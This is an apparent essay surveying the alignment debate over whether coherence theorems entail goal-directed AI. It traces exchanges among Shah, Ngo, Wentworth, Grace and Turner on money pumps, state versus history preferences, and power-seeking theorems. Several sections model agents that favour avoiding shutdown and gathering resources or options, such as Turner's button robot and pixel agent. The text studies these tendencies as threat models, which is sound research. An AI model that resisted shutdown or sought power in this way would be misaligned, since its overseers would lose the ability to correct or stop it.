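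| How goal-directed will humans make AI systems? | Relatively; they will probably resist most changes to their goals unless people work to prevent it | Doesn't know; depends strongly on training |
| Do slightly goal-directed systems tend to become more so? | Probably | Unlikely at low intelligence, plausible at higher levels |

The robot that moves twice is the simplest illustration of the second answer. If each of its four complete histories is assigned a utility at random, each is equally likely to have the highest. Maximizing such a function therefore looks just like following a random policy, and goal-directed behavior is rare, at least when utility functions are drawn this way. People design AI very differently.

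Filan was less happy with the title. In his view, coherence arguments include the claim that an agent won't agree to hand over unlimited dollars for nothing, which does imply some degree of goal-direction. Shah replied that no theorem forbids giving money away, and that he might do so because he trusted the recipient to spend it better or valued the recipient's happiness. Filan explained that he had meant theorems that take the agent's refusal as an axiom. That makes his argument valid, but the axiom already assumes something about what the agent wants.

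Kosoy also accepted Shah's core argument, but thought he had misread Yudkowsky. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky argued that *if* an agent is goal-directed, then it must be an expected-utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematical model for agents of that kind. Shah was attacking the inference in the opposite direction, from maximizing expected utility to having goals. (Kosoy also doubted that people could do without goal-directed AI, which is a separate disagreement.)

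Yudkowsky's text mostly supports Kosoy. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he describes the lesson of the money pump as a consistency requirement on "whatever preferences are there". He stipulates that Robert, the hospital administrator, wants to save as many lives as possible, and later says he hasn't proved by pure logic that Robert must want this. Alice's trades are a mistake only if apples have some positive value to her. In each case Yudkowsky assumes the agent wants something and then works out how the agent should pursue it.

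But he also writes that if a powerful machine intelligence isn't visibly defeating its own purposes, it may make sense to think of it as if it had a coherent preference ordering. He doesn't argue there that the machine wants anything, but a reader with a general worry about AI could easily think the essay had shown that it does. Shah found the same problem in Yudkowsky's talk *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*. Yudkowsky assumes goals in the talk when he says that the programmers give the AI "objects of concern", but Shah thought this assumption was easy to miss.

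The question had already come up in early 2019, in the comments on Ngo's reply to Shah. Shah suggested that Yudkowsky was really arguing that intelligence implies expected-utility maximization. If so, the only way to influence a superintelligent AI would be through its utility function, and one could dismiss any alignment proposal that didn't change that function. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, answered that Yudkowsky had explicitly allowed for intelligent agents that are not highly optimized and so need not look coherent. Another commenter added that Yudkowsky gave only a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to threaten humanity would have undergone strong, general optimization.

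Shah conceded that people don't usually call the negation of a theorem merely "unlikely". He became less confident in his reading but would still have bet on it at even odds. He also pointed out that he never named Yudkowsky in his series of posts and only linked to his writing as the best explanation of the view. Dai thought the attribution mattered more than Shah allowed, because people who can't judge technical claims rely on researchers' reputations, and one shouldn't say a researcher made an error without being sure of it.

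In his contribution to the 2018 review, Shah said it didn't really matter whether Yudkowsky had made the claim, because readers came away believing it. He still agreed with his post and was somewhat sad that it was still needed, since he had expected the point to be obvious once someone made it. He said the post would have been extremely useful to him a little over two years earlier, and later recalled that he used to hear people make essentially the same mistake fairly often.

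The best evidence that people held the view is Shah's testimony about himself and the people around him. That testimony is believable, and Kosoy agreed that the mistake was worth correcting if people were making it. But the two works by Yudkowsky that Shah cited both contain the assumption he said was missing from the argument. Shah's claim that they give no reason to expect the assumption to be true of AI is better supported.

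### From "imply" to "entail"

Shah first published the post as *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, and Fernandez's reply still has the old wording in its title. The change resulted from an exchange with Grace in 2021. She had read Shah as denying that coherence arguments make goal-directed behavior any more likely, and had written her own post to argue that they do. Shah replied that she had misunderstood which claim he was arguing against. He meant only that if an agent might not care about anything, principles of rationality can't show that it cares about something. Because this misunderstanding was common, he asked for advice on making the post clearer.

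Grace suggested that Shah change his title. She noted that "imply" tends to be probabilistic in ordinary speech, whereas Shah meant it in the logical sense. Smoke implies fire in the everyday sense because where there is smoke there is usually fire, but it doesn't *entail* fire, since there can be smoke without it. She also offered the more explicit "Coherence arguments require that the system care about something", but Shah chose "entail".

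He had considered a bigger change in an earlier discussion. After conceding that expected-utility maximization has real content if one knows what a system would do in other circumstances, he wrote that perhaps coherence arguments did then imply goal-directed behavior in some sense. If so, he would retitle the post "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk" and consider it effectively the same post.

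When the dispute resumed in 2026, one commenter called the new title false and said it had led many people astray, although the post made a valid point if one ignored the title. This commenter used "coherence arguments" for a wide range of arguments, including ones about how training shapes an AI, and many of those do entail goals. Another commenter defended the title, saying that the usual arguments assume only that an agent is good at satisfying its own preferences, whatever they are. Defining a coherent agent instead as one that effectively brings about future outcomes would make goal-directedness follow partly by definition.

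## Does coherence say more when preferences are about states or resources?

Shah's construction works because it lets an agent care about whole histories. People who wanted to defend the coherence arguments usually proposed restricting preferences to world states (how the world is at one moment, not how it got that way) or to resources such as money and energy. Under that restriction, the fruit trader looks foolish again, since it ends up with the same apple and less money. But the VNM axioms don't limit what an agent may care about, so the restriction is an additional assumption.

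### Two definitions of coherent behavior

Ngo examined the repair in February 2019, two months after Shah's post, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. He began by pointing out that the VNM theorem is about an agent's hypothetical preferences at a single moment, between lotteries whose probabilities it knows, while Yudkowsky's prediction is about what people will see an advanced AI do over time, in a world it knows imperfectly. Applying the theorem to the prediction therefore requires a definition of coherence for behavior over time, and Ngo considered two.

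Under the state definition, a world state's reward doesn't depend on what came before it. An action's value is the reward it leads to next plus the value of acting optimally from there. An agent is coherent if some assignment of rewards to states makes each of its observed actions the best one available. Under the history definition, each action is a choice between lotteries over complete histories of the world. An agent is coherent if some consistent set of preferences over those histories fits everything it does.

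Whether Yudkowsky's traveler, who pays $50 for each leg of a circle through three cities, is incoherent depends on the definition. Suppose a day in San Francisco is worth 3, a day in San Jose 2 and a day in Berkeley 1. Circling averages 2 a day, while staying in San Francisco averages 3. No other values would make circling better than staying in the best city, because an average can't exceed the largest of the values. If all three cities are worth the same, circling is as good as staying, but the fares are wasted. So the traveler is incoherent if they care only about where they are and how much money they have, but may be coherent if they care about histories, because they may like round trips.

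Yudkowsky used the traveler as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky didn't have preferences over histories in mind. Shah had pointed out that any sequence of actions is coherent if preferences are defined over histories. Ngo considered this a decisive objection to that definition, which left him with the one based on preferences over states.

He then found that the state definition rules out some reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. In year 600 there may be no record of whether anybody read it in year 312, or somebody may have faked the record, so no single state of the world determines whether the author has succeeded. Shah gave Ngo a similar example of a musician who wants to play an entire great song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing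 they had played the rest. Ngo thought the same was true of much of morality. Almost everybody cares to some extent about keeping their promises or acting virtuously, which involves caring about how things come about.

The state definition also counts every sequence of actions as coherent, because an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without acting against its preferences. One could exclude agents that are indifferent too often, but would then have to decide how often is too often. A commenter pointed out that exact ties almost never occur if one draws the rewards at random from a continuous range, which makes the exclusion less arbitrary but doesn't remove the other problems.

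Imperfect information creates another loophole. An agent can only do what is best according to its beliefs, and an observer can't infer those beliefs from its behavior. A robot that keeps pushing at a locked door might be certain that the door opens on the hundredth push. Any finite stretch of behavior is sensible under some set of starting beliefs, however bizarre. Ngo saw no agreed way to say which beliefs are reasonable.

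Finally, nobody returns to exactly the same state, which is the same point Dreier makes about repeated choices. The traveler who gets back to San Francisco is older and has new memories. People ignore such differences because they don't care about them, but a machine could care about them a great deal without violating any coherence theorem.

Ngo concluded that the prediction is meaningful only with a list of qualifications. The machine would have to be coherent about outcomes as humans classify them, excluding goals spread over time, and it would need reasonable beliefs and not too much indifference. The theorems don't apply to this qualified prediction, because they are about mathematical objects and not about what humans find important. He thought it better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

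Ngo later added a note to the original version saying he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the overall argument. He also rewrote much of the Alignment Forum version, adding the objections about indifference and strange beliefs. He left out an earlier complaint that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. A commenter had called this complaint pretty false, arguing that an agent that expects its future self to have different goals could agree with that self to pursue a mixture of both, which seems strictly better than working against each other. Ngo hadn't considered this, but he had never put much weight on the complaint, since a very capable agent would have good reason to preserve its goals anyway.

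### Outcomes that somebody might care about

Wei Dai thought the argument could be saved without choosing between states and histories. He proposed treating histories as one outcome whenever no optimization process in our world, such as evolution, training or engineers improving a product, is likely to distinguish between them. Two histories in which a robot twitches in slightly different random patterns would then be the same outcome, because no such process is likely to select for one pattern over the other. No utility function could favor either pattern, so Shah's construction would fail for the twitching robot.

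This does make coherence non-trivial, and it fits Yudkowsky's reasoning, which was about losses that an optimization process would detect and remove. Ngo replied that the argument now rests on facts about which agents people or other processes will build, and he didn't think coherence helped much in arguing from such facts. Dai himself wasn't sure what larger conclusion the repaired argument was meant to support.

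Another commenter suggested that agents with distant goals should look more as if they cared about states, since most of what they do along the way matters to them only as a means. An agent that wants a bridge standing in fifty years has little reason to care what order the trucks arrive in. Ngo answered that this would also be true if one extended the meaning of "state" to cover a period of time. In that case, the musician's song and the author's book could count as states too.

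### Resources as a measuring stick

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that coherence says more when preferences are about resources in a review of Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He complained that critics kept attacking the VNM theorem, which Yudkowsky's essay never mentions and which Wentworth hardly considered a coherence theorem. The VNM theorem takes probabilities as given, whereas Wald's complete class theorem and a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derive them from the agent's choices. Wentworth said that such theorems roughly establish that a system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer under some probabilities or wastes resources.

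Wentworth granted that one can technically describe every system as maximizing utility, yet Yudkowsky gives several examples of people who fail to do so. Wentworth's explanation was that the theorems implicitly assume that there are resources and that the system generally wants more of them. An observer can then use those resources to measure the system's preferences. If an agent pays a dollar to turn X into Y, it prefers Y to X. If it could have reached the same result for less money in every possible outcome, it has wasted money, and the observer can't explain away the waste by supposing that the agent valued the steps along the way. The agent need not want money for its own sake, as long as it can spend money on something it does want.

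Shah's agent always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Under this assumption, it now counts as wasting money when it accepts one fruit trade after another until it is broke.

Shah replied that he had read the essay carefully and still held his objection. He was about 98% confident that no particular coherence theorem would change it. He agreed that the theorems have consequences if one assumes that resources exist, that the agent has no preferences about how it uses them, and that it can exchange them for something it does have preferences about. But these were additional premises, and he thought Yudkowsky had slipped in the one about resources without argument in his talk on alignment.

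Wentworth answered that limited resources are everywhere. Even a bacterium searching for food has to use energy efficiently, so coherence theorems should yield predictions about it. If those predictions were wrong, biologists would learn something about the bacterium or natural selection. He added that engineers can often work out what a system would do in situations it never meets, which makes it much harder to explain its behavior with arbitrary preferences over histories.

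Suppose a robot's last move takes it from one of two rooms to either a red square or a blue one, and only the final square can have value. The robot would go to red from the left room and to blue from the right room. If it prefers red, its choice from the right room is a mistake, and if it prefers blue, its choice from the left room is. The two choices are coherent only if the robot is indifferent between the squares. An observer who watches a single run sees only one choice, which fits a preference, so the observer also needs to know what the robot would do from the other room. Wentworth returned to the question in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), using a similar setting in which an agent values only the final state.

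Shah did not dispute this for any given system, where it is often obvious what counts as a resource. He was objecting to an argument for AI risk that assumes only that a future machine is intelligent, and he asked how anyone could infer from that alone what the machine would do in other circumstances. Wentworth accepted this answer and said they basically agreed. He still thought many readers had come away from Shah's post believing that coherence arguments were much harder to apply to real systems than they are.

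Wentworth also acknowledged weaknesses in the theorems. An idealized financial market throws no resources away, but in general it doesn't behave like a single utility maximizer, because it has internal state, such as which traders are currently rich. He suspected that the right theorem was still undiscovered and would derive resources instead of assuming them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later went further in *There are no coherence theorems*, denying that any theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility must throw resources away. One commenter called Thornley's title plainly wrong and wanted a more compelling case against completeness, the axiom at issue in much of that dispute.

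A more basic problem with using resources to show that AI will have goals is that the argument may be circular. Wentworth thought instrumental convergence gave a strong reason to expect the agents we care about to want resources, though he added that the theorems don't contain this reason and that the steps are far from trivial. But instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that already have goals. They want energy, for example, because it helps them achieve those goals. If the assumption that agents want resources rests on this claim, it can help describe what goal-directed agents do but can't show that an AI will be one.

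### Counting preferences instead of excluding them

In 2021, Turner instead asked how most coherent agents would behave, and found that this depends on what their preferences are about.

Suppose a robot has two buttons, A and B, and presses one at each of three steps. If it presses A first, it shuts itself off, and its later presses have no effect. If it presses B first, its next two presses take it to one of four other end states, so there are five end states in total, including being off.

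If the five end states are ranked at random, without ties, each is equally likely to come first, so being off comes first in one-fifth of the rankings. In the rest, the best end state is reached by pressing B, so pressing B is best with a probability of 80%.

Suppose instead that the robot's preferences are about the sequence of buttons it chooses. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences, because in the mathematics the robot keeps choosing after it is off, though its choices no longer have any effect. Four begin with A and four with B. If the eight are ranked at random, a sequence beginning with B ranks highest exactly half the time, so knowing that the robot is coherent doesn't help an observer guess whether it will shut itself off.

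Turner's result doesn't require the utilities to come from any particular distribution. Any five different numbers, such as 100, 7, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the five end states in 120 ways. Being off gets the highest number in 24 of them, and in the other 96 the robot should press B. Because the VNM theorem matches every coherent set of preferences with a utility function, the same proportion holds for coherent preferences. Turner considers coherence over states to be evidence, though not proof, that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open.

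Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. In the robot's case, the symmetry is that one can swap being off with any of the four end states behind B. Shah, one of the co-authors, had never denied that agents with the right kind of preferences would seek power. He had denied only that coherence supplies those preferences.

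The effect can be far larger than 80%. Turner imagined an agent that watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at every step. Flipping one particular pixel at the start "kills" the agent, which then loses all control over what it sees. With a 100-by-100 image and 50 steps, dying leaves only one possible sequence of images, while surviving leaves 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶. If utility depends on the whole sequence of images, dying is best for at most about one in 10¹⁹⁶ of the ways to distribute utilities among the sequences. If utility can also depend on the agent's own actions, the advantage of surviving disappears.

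Preferences over states lie in between. A two-by-two image has only 16 possible forms, so a surviving agent can end on at most 16 images, though it could produce about 3 × 10²⁹ different sequences in 50 steps. The danger in these models therefore comes from an agent caring about what happens in the world rather than which actions it takes. Turner mentioned that one way to avoid such preferences is to design agents that choose each action by whether an overseer would approve of it.

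One of his readers recalled an experiment with a chess program whose designers had replaced its judgment of positions with random numbers. Versions that looked further ahead still beat versions that didn't, because they moved toward positions in which their pieces had more legal moves. Having more moves gives the program more random values to choose from, so the best one tends to be higher. In a simplified case where values are random between 0 and 1, the best of 30 options averages about 0.97 and the best of five about 0.83. The program had no sensible goal, but assigning values to positions was enough to make it favor those that left it more options.

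### How much the counting depends on the description

These proportions depend on how one divides the world into states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) traces Turner's result to agents' tendency to avoid a state that can lead only to itself, since entering it gives up all their other options. Many models represent shutdown as such a state. If the robot in the example could shut itself off in any of four rooms, and each room counted as a different end state, each button would lead to four end states and B would lose its advantage.

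Turner described a case in which the difference between states and histories vanishes. If the laws of a world are reversible and the agent can see everything, each sequence of actions leads to a different state, so preferences over states can be as arbitrary as preferences over histories. Ngo had made nearly the same observation in a footnote, but set it aside because he didn't think predictions about AI should depend on such low-level features of physics. The same thing would happen with the robot if every choice, even after shutdown, left a scratch on its casing. It would then have eight end states, four on each side. Restricting preferences to states therefore makes them less arbitrary only when combined with a judgment about which differences matter, which was Ngo's complaint about the state definition.

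Turner's results may also depend on which preferences machines will really have. A commenter asked whether the results would hold if simple utility functions were more likely than complicated ones. Another replied that they would, because swapping two outcomes makes a function only slightly more complicated. This second commenter then withdrew the argument as mistaken, but still expected something similar to hold in practice. The theorem also assumes an agent that always acts optimally, which no trained system does. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, and found that the tendency to seek power remains for many ways of making decisions, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them toward different outcomes.

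Philosophers who later studied the same question found smaller effects than Turner's examples suggest. J. Dmitri Gallow considered agents whose basic desires are drawn at random and asked which choices rationality would then favor. He found biases toward leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires and having more choices later. He found no bias toward the other means on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known list, such as acquiring resources and improving one's own intelligence. Gallow thought these results gave at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

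Christian Tarsney concluded in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may not predict much. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a key to the bank and a key to the laboratory open different doors. The robot's buttons are an unusually easy case because one of them leaves the robot no choices. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions more generally how much such theorems can tell us about whether AI will soon threaten humanity's existence.

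### A theorem that starts with a goal

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved an older result by assuming the agent's goal from the outset. Their paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, aims to put Omohundro's argument about drives into mathematical form. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, so how the regions reached those states doesn't matter.

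An agent that doesn't care at all about a region, such as the one where humans live, might still use it for resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for using such a region a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and causes no permanent loss, though it may need some resources to carry out. For instance, building solar panels takes energy, but the panels later replace that energy. If the agent has enough spare resources to carry out such a plan, doing so never lowers its utility.

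That alone doesn't give the agent a reason to take over the region. Suppose it has enough energy to build a small telescope worth 1, but to build a large one worth 3 it would need to put solar panels on a field it doesn't care about. It will cover the field. But if it wants only the small telescope, covering the field and leaving it alone are equally good. Resources have positive value only if the agent's best strategy includes something it can't do without them.

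In this model, extra resources can never make an agent worse off, because they only add to what it can do. If they help it reach a better final state, it will take them unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. It will trade and cooperate with others only while this is more useful to it than taking what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems aren't difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

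Turner's theorem is stronger in one respect, because it covers most utility functions over states without specifying which outcomes each one favors. But neither result gives a reason to think an AI's preferences will be about states. Both assume it, one in its definition of the agent and the other as a condition for the result to hold.

### Is "rational over states" an extra assumption?

Shah debated this point with a commenter in late 2021, in the comments on issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest that he edited. He repeated that coherence arguments need another assumption, such as the existence of a resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. The commenter replied that coherence arguments are sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent *over*. Any coherence argument has to specify that, so on this view Shah was treating part of the argument as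 an extra assumption.

Shah offered a sentence that he thought both of them would reject: a superintelligent AI will be VNM-rational, and therefore it will pursue convergent instrumental subgoals (survival, resources and so on). To make it valid, one would need two steps:

- *Something* implies that the AI is VNM-rational over outcomes that are world states.
- Being VNM-rational over such outcomes implies that it pursues those subgoals.

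An argument that starts with an agent that is rational over states needs only the second step, and no assumption seems to be missing. Turner's theorem supports that step for most preferences, though not all. But Shah wanted an argument that there is a real chance people will build an AI that causes a catastrophe. Such an argument can't simply assume an agent of this kind, so it has to replace the word "something" with a reason to expect one.

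Shah thought they were only debating the meaning of "assumption", which seems right as far as the mathematics goes. He also said it was not obviously true that an AI would be rational over states, and a forecast depends a good deal on whether there is a reason to expect that it would be. The most promising reasons concern how developers train AI and what they train it to do, which the VNM theorem doesn't address.

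## Do coherence arguments still push agents toward goals?

Grace didn't dispute Shah's proof. In March 2021 she agreed that an agent could be coherent and still have no goals, and that people might be able to build one if they tried hard enough. But people who forecast AI want to know how likely such an agent is, and coherence arguments could make it much less likely without making it impossible. Grace argued that these arguments point to a pressure on many agents to change in ways that tend to make them more goal-directed.

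Grace first addressed the objection that fitting some utility function is no evidence of having goals, since any behavior fits one. She answered that this treats coherence as a property of behavior alone. The preferences an observer invents to fit an agent's behavior may not be the agent's own, and the agent's own preferences may conflict with one another.

### Conflicts that behavior doesn't show

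Suppose a creature called Alex lies twitching on the ground. Shah's recipe gives a utility function that rates those exact twitches above everything else. But suppose Alex has preferences and beliefs that don't clearly favor these twitches. Perhaps it wants both to reach some food and to stay hidden, and keeps starting to do one and then the other. If Alex can notice and correct the conflict, it will, and its behavior will change.

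Coherence can therefore change how likely a behavior is without ruling any behavior out. Among a hundred twitching creatures, five might want exactly those twitches, while the other 95 have conflicting urges that they can resolve. After they do, perhaps only five creatures still twitch, so twitching has become rare without becoming irrational.

It isn't obvious that anything inside a machine counts as a "preference" apart from its behavior. Grace found it helpful to think about groups. In Grace's example, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will agree to the other's trip. Neither car moves, so an observer would infer the same behavioral preferences for both. The couples' internal preferences differ, and the difference matters for prediction because the second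 car will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Grace thinks the mechanisms inside a single agent can conflict in the same way.

Her more realistic example is an AI shopping assistant, Assistant-Bot. It offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for an evening-only membership, when the $5 one had no such restriction.

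If Assistant-Bot just likes agreeing to things, its choices have satisfied its preferences. Suppose instead that it wants its user to have money and a membership, preferably a good one. Then it valued the extra morning classes at $2 or more when it bought them, but at $1 or less when it gave them up along with everything else the gym offers before evening. Because it wants the user to have money, it has its own reason to change a policy that wastes a dollar every week.

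### Who would remove the conflict

An incentive has no effect unless somebody or something responds to it. Grace described three routes, which resemble Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting an agent to stop paying for circular taxi trips:

- The agent notices that its preferences conflict and reforms them.
- The people or selection procedures that produce the agent make it more coherent, because they want it to succeed.
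- Coherent agents have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

Grace worked out only the first route. She expected the others to be similar but said she hadn't thought them through.

The two routes differ in at least one way. Suppose an AI values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on all other days. These preferences are coherent, so the AI has no internal reason to revise them. But if its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they could have done better, so the owner has a reason to change the AI. Pressure from the makers can therefore reach agents that internal pressure can't, including agents without any internal preferences, but it depends on what the makers want.

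### Why reform would favor goals

Becoming more coherent sounds harmless if even the twitching robot counts as coherent. To explain why it might still lead agents toward ordinary goals, Grace offered several hypotheses that she called initially plausible.

She expected agents to end up much like they were before, but with less internal conflict. For example, a creature that will trade a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades or something unrelated.

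She also expected coherent agents to waste less effort working against themselves, and so to have more effect on whatever they care about. A company that keeps rotating between three chief executives with different plans will spend much of its effort undoing earlier work. Similarly, if two people share a car and one drives north at 60 miles an hour for three hours, then the other drives south at the same speed for two, they end up 60 miles north of where they started. A single driver could have gone 300 miles in either direction in that time.

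If both hypotheses are true, reform makes an individual agent more goal-directed, rather than just raising the average while many agents get worse. A creature that lost interest in balls and wanted to ride dolphins instead might be perfectly coherent but accomplish nothing if there were no dolphins around. A creature that settles on a price of twelve keeps doing what it did before, a little more effectively.

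Finally, Grace thought that reform would rarely produce Shah's twitching robot or complete indifference. She argued that AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about things like money, points and clicks, so they should end up pursuing those more shrewdly.

The argument depends mostly on the first hypothesis, and whether that holds depends on how an agent repairs itself. One reader suggested that a creature might install a simple hack against one particular money pump rather than make all its preferences coherent. Assistant-Bot could adopt a rule against evening discounts, which would save the dollar without settling how much it values mornings. If full coherence takes a lot of effort, workarounds like this will often be the better choice, and each one reduces the pressure for further reform. Another reader pointed out that people pursue several goals at once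 and often accept less than the maximum of each, so pressure toward having goals need not make an agent single-minded.

Grace concluded only that coherence pushes at least weakly toward goals and therefore toward risk, not that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the force is. Humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. She didn't think this settled the matter for machines, which have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long to develop. Other forces may also have kept people inconsistent, since hypocrisy, for example, can benefit a social animal. And if a creature has only tendencies to behave in certain ways and nothing like preferences, coherence arguments may not apply to it directly.

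### Weak goals and strong goals

Shah replied that he had objected only to inferring goals from intelligence. If one assumes that an agent cares about things, and that these things are fairly simple, he thought the argument from coherence worked. Grace then proposed a distinction that both of them could use. An agent *weakly has goals* if it has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes. It *strongly has goals* if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, as an expected-utility maximizer with ordinary preferences would. She restated the argument that Shah was attacking:

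1. There will be superintelligent machines.
2. They will weakly have goals.
3. Anything that weakly has goals has a reason to reform until it strongly has them.
4. So there will be superintelligent machines that strongly have goals.

Shah confirmed that he was disputing the second step, which doesn't follow from logic or mathematics. He thought the third made sense but didn't know how strong its effect was. Grace had assumed that coherence arguments were only about the third step, so she had read his original title as denying that step.

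They also agreed that agents lie along a gradient from no goals through weak goals to strong ones, and that a force pulls them toward the strong end. The force probably doesn't exist for agents with no goals at all, and nobody knew how strong it is for the rest. It could become substantial as soon as an agent has the slightest drive toward anything, or it could stay weak until the agent is already close to the strong end.

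If the push toward goals is substantial in almost all systems, people who want to build AI without strong goals have to keep it from having even weak ones. But if the push is substantial only in systems that are already strongly goal-directed, a system with a few mild and conflicting tendencies could stay as it is for a long time.

Another commenter tried to make the argument without assuming much of a goal. The commenter described an AI that answers questions and spends its computing steps making its model of the world more consistent, and suggested that if it were connected to additional memory, it would probably start writing to that memory to hold a larger consistent model. Shah didn't believe this. He said one could train a language model to reason step by step and give it commands for writing to an external database, and he predicted that it wouldn't start using the database in any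 particularly useful way unless people trained it to. A much more intelligent system might, but he thought that depended on the details of how it worked.

Shah also doubted that an AI's degree of coherence has much effect on whether it causes a catastrophe. He worried about one kind of thinking, in which an AI considers many plans, predicts their consequences, rates them by a simple metric that doesn't match human values, and carries out the highest-rated plan. For systems that don't work like this, he saw little connection between how coherent they were and whether they would take over the world.

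### Ngo's health points

Ngo thought that Grace and Shah were agreeing about something nobody had defined. He said he didn't know what it meant for a real agent to reform into an expected-utility maximizer, and he didn't think anyone else did either, but he didn't say that the third step was false.

Shah had shown that a purely behavioral definition of coherence applies to everything. To avoid this, Grace defined coherence partly by what is inside the agent. She suggested that an internal preference is something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this again defines preferences by behavior. He sympathized, since cognitive science doesn't yet offer a better definition, but he thought it left her open to Shah's original criticism.

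Ngo explained the problem with an analogy. Characters in many computer games have health points and die when these reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points in some class of games, such as that having more is always better. People also die if they take too much damage, so they must have something like health points too, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how many a person has or that the theorems apply to people. Ngo thought that expected utility was also clearly related to something important in real agents, but that nobody understood the relation well and the mathematics made the arguments look stronger than they were.

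Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher in the discussion, used the analogy to make the opposite point. He imagined a proof that a rational doctor deciding whom to treat first must act as if each patient had a number of health points. In his example, a patient who reaches zero very probably dies, and similar injuries take similar numbers of points from different people, so a bullet in the thigh takes five points from anyone. Kokotajlo thought such a proof would be a massive step forward in understanding medicine and risk, even if it took for granted what "damage" and "die" mean.

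Ngo agreed that such a system would be great if it helped doctors set priorities, and compared it to the use of utilities in economics. But he expected things to go badly if doctors used it to design an artificial liver, because aiming for the most health points would teach them nothing about cells, tissues or metabolism. He thought researchers were making a similar mistake when they used utilities to reason about how to design AI. To understand goals, they would need to study concepts, instincts and desires, and how these fit into thinking as a whole.

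Another participant hoped that assumptions about how agents think would narrow the permitted utility functions to ones that captured most of what matters about goals. Ngo replied that AI research in its early decades had largely tried to map internal concepts onto mathematical formalisms, and had failed badly. He considered the comparison loose, and meant it to encourage the participant to explain what would be different this time.

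Ngo's objection is weaker against the example of the parked couples than against the third step. We can see that the couples are in different situations, and that one of the cars is likely to move, without a theory of marriage or a utility function for the car. Conflict inside a system can be real and help us predict what the system will do even if we can't define the conflict exactly. But Grace also needed to say where resolving the conflict leads, and "becoming an expected-utility maximizer" is precise only if we can say which utility function the resulting agent has and what that function is about.

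### Would an incoherent agent want to change?

Grace wrote in a footnote to her March post that she wasn't sure a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. She returned to the question in June 2021, asking whether incoherent entities have any stronger reason to become more coherent than to become less coherent.

The fruit trader loses three cents, but it also makes three swaps that it considers improvements, each worth more to it than a cent. Grace asked why the trader should change its preferences because of the lost money and ignore the improvements, when it is equally committed to valuing both.

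Incoherence in some of an agent's preferences can spread to others. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It starts with two apples, sells one for $2, and buys two more for $1 each. It now has three apples, and it was indifferent about every swap. It can go back to two by selling two apples for $1 each and buying one for $2. So it is implicitly indifferent between two apples and three, and by repeating the process, between two and any larger number. If it also thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two. Grace compared this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that can justify any evaluation can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

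She noticed that real people who are slightly inconsistent don't regard all outcomes as equal, and people seemed to her to become more consistent over time. She wanted to know why, and whether the reason would apply to an alien mind.

One reader answered with an account of how human preferences might form. Nobody can hold a whole future in mind, so people attend to one aspect at a time. Someone might prefer five lovely plates plus ten ugly ones to the five lovely plates alone because more is better, five OK plates to those fifteen because their average quality is higher, and the five lovely plates to the five OK ones for the same reason, which completes a circle. But if somebody charges 25 cents for each switch, the person will soon compare their situation with the one three switches earlier and see that they have the same plates and 75 cents less.

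This partly answers Grace, because it explains why the comparison across the whole circle should count for more than the individual swaps. The person wants more plates and nicer ones. After a full circle, they have no more plates, no nicer ones, and less money, so going around again serves none of their wishes. People who notice and avoid such patterns get more of everything they want, and the habit grows. An agent that has only the three comparisons, with no underlying wishes behind them, doesn't have this reason to stop. The reader also assumed from the beginning that the person cares about future states, and expected designers to build AI that does too.

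Another reply was that the general claim is false, since a rock has no tendency to acquire a goal. The claim does hold for living creatures, on this view, because those that oscillate endlessly waste energy and lose out to others. That may well be correct, but it replaces Grace's first route with her third. If agents become coherent mainly because competition eliminates incoherent ones, how coherent AI becomes depends on how harsh that competition is.

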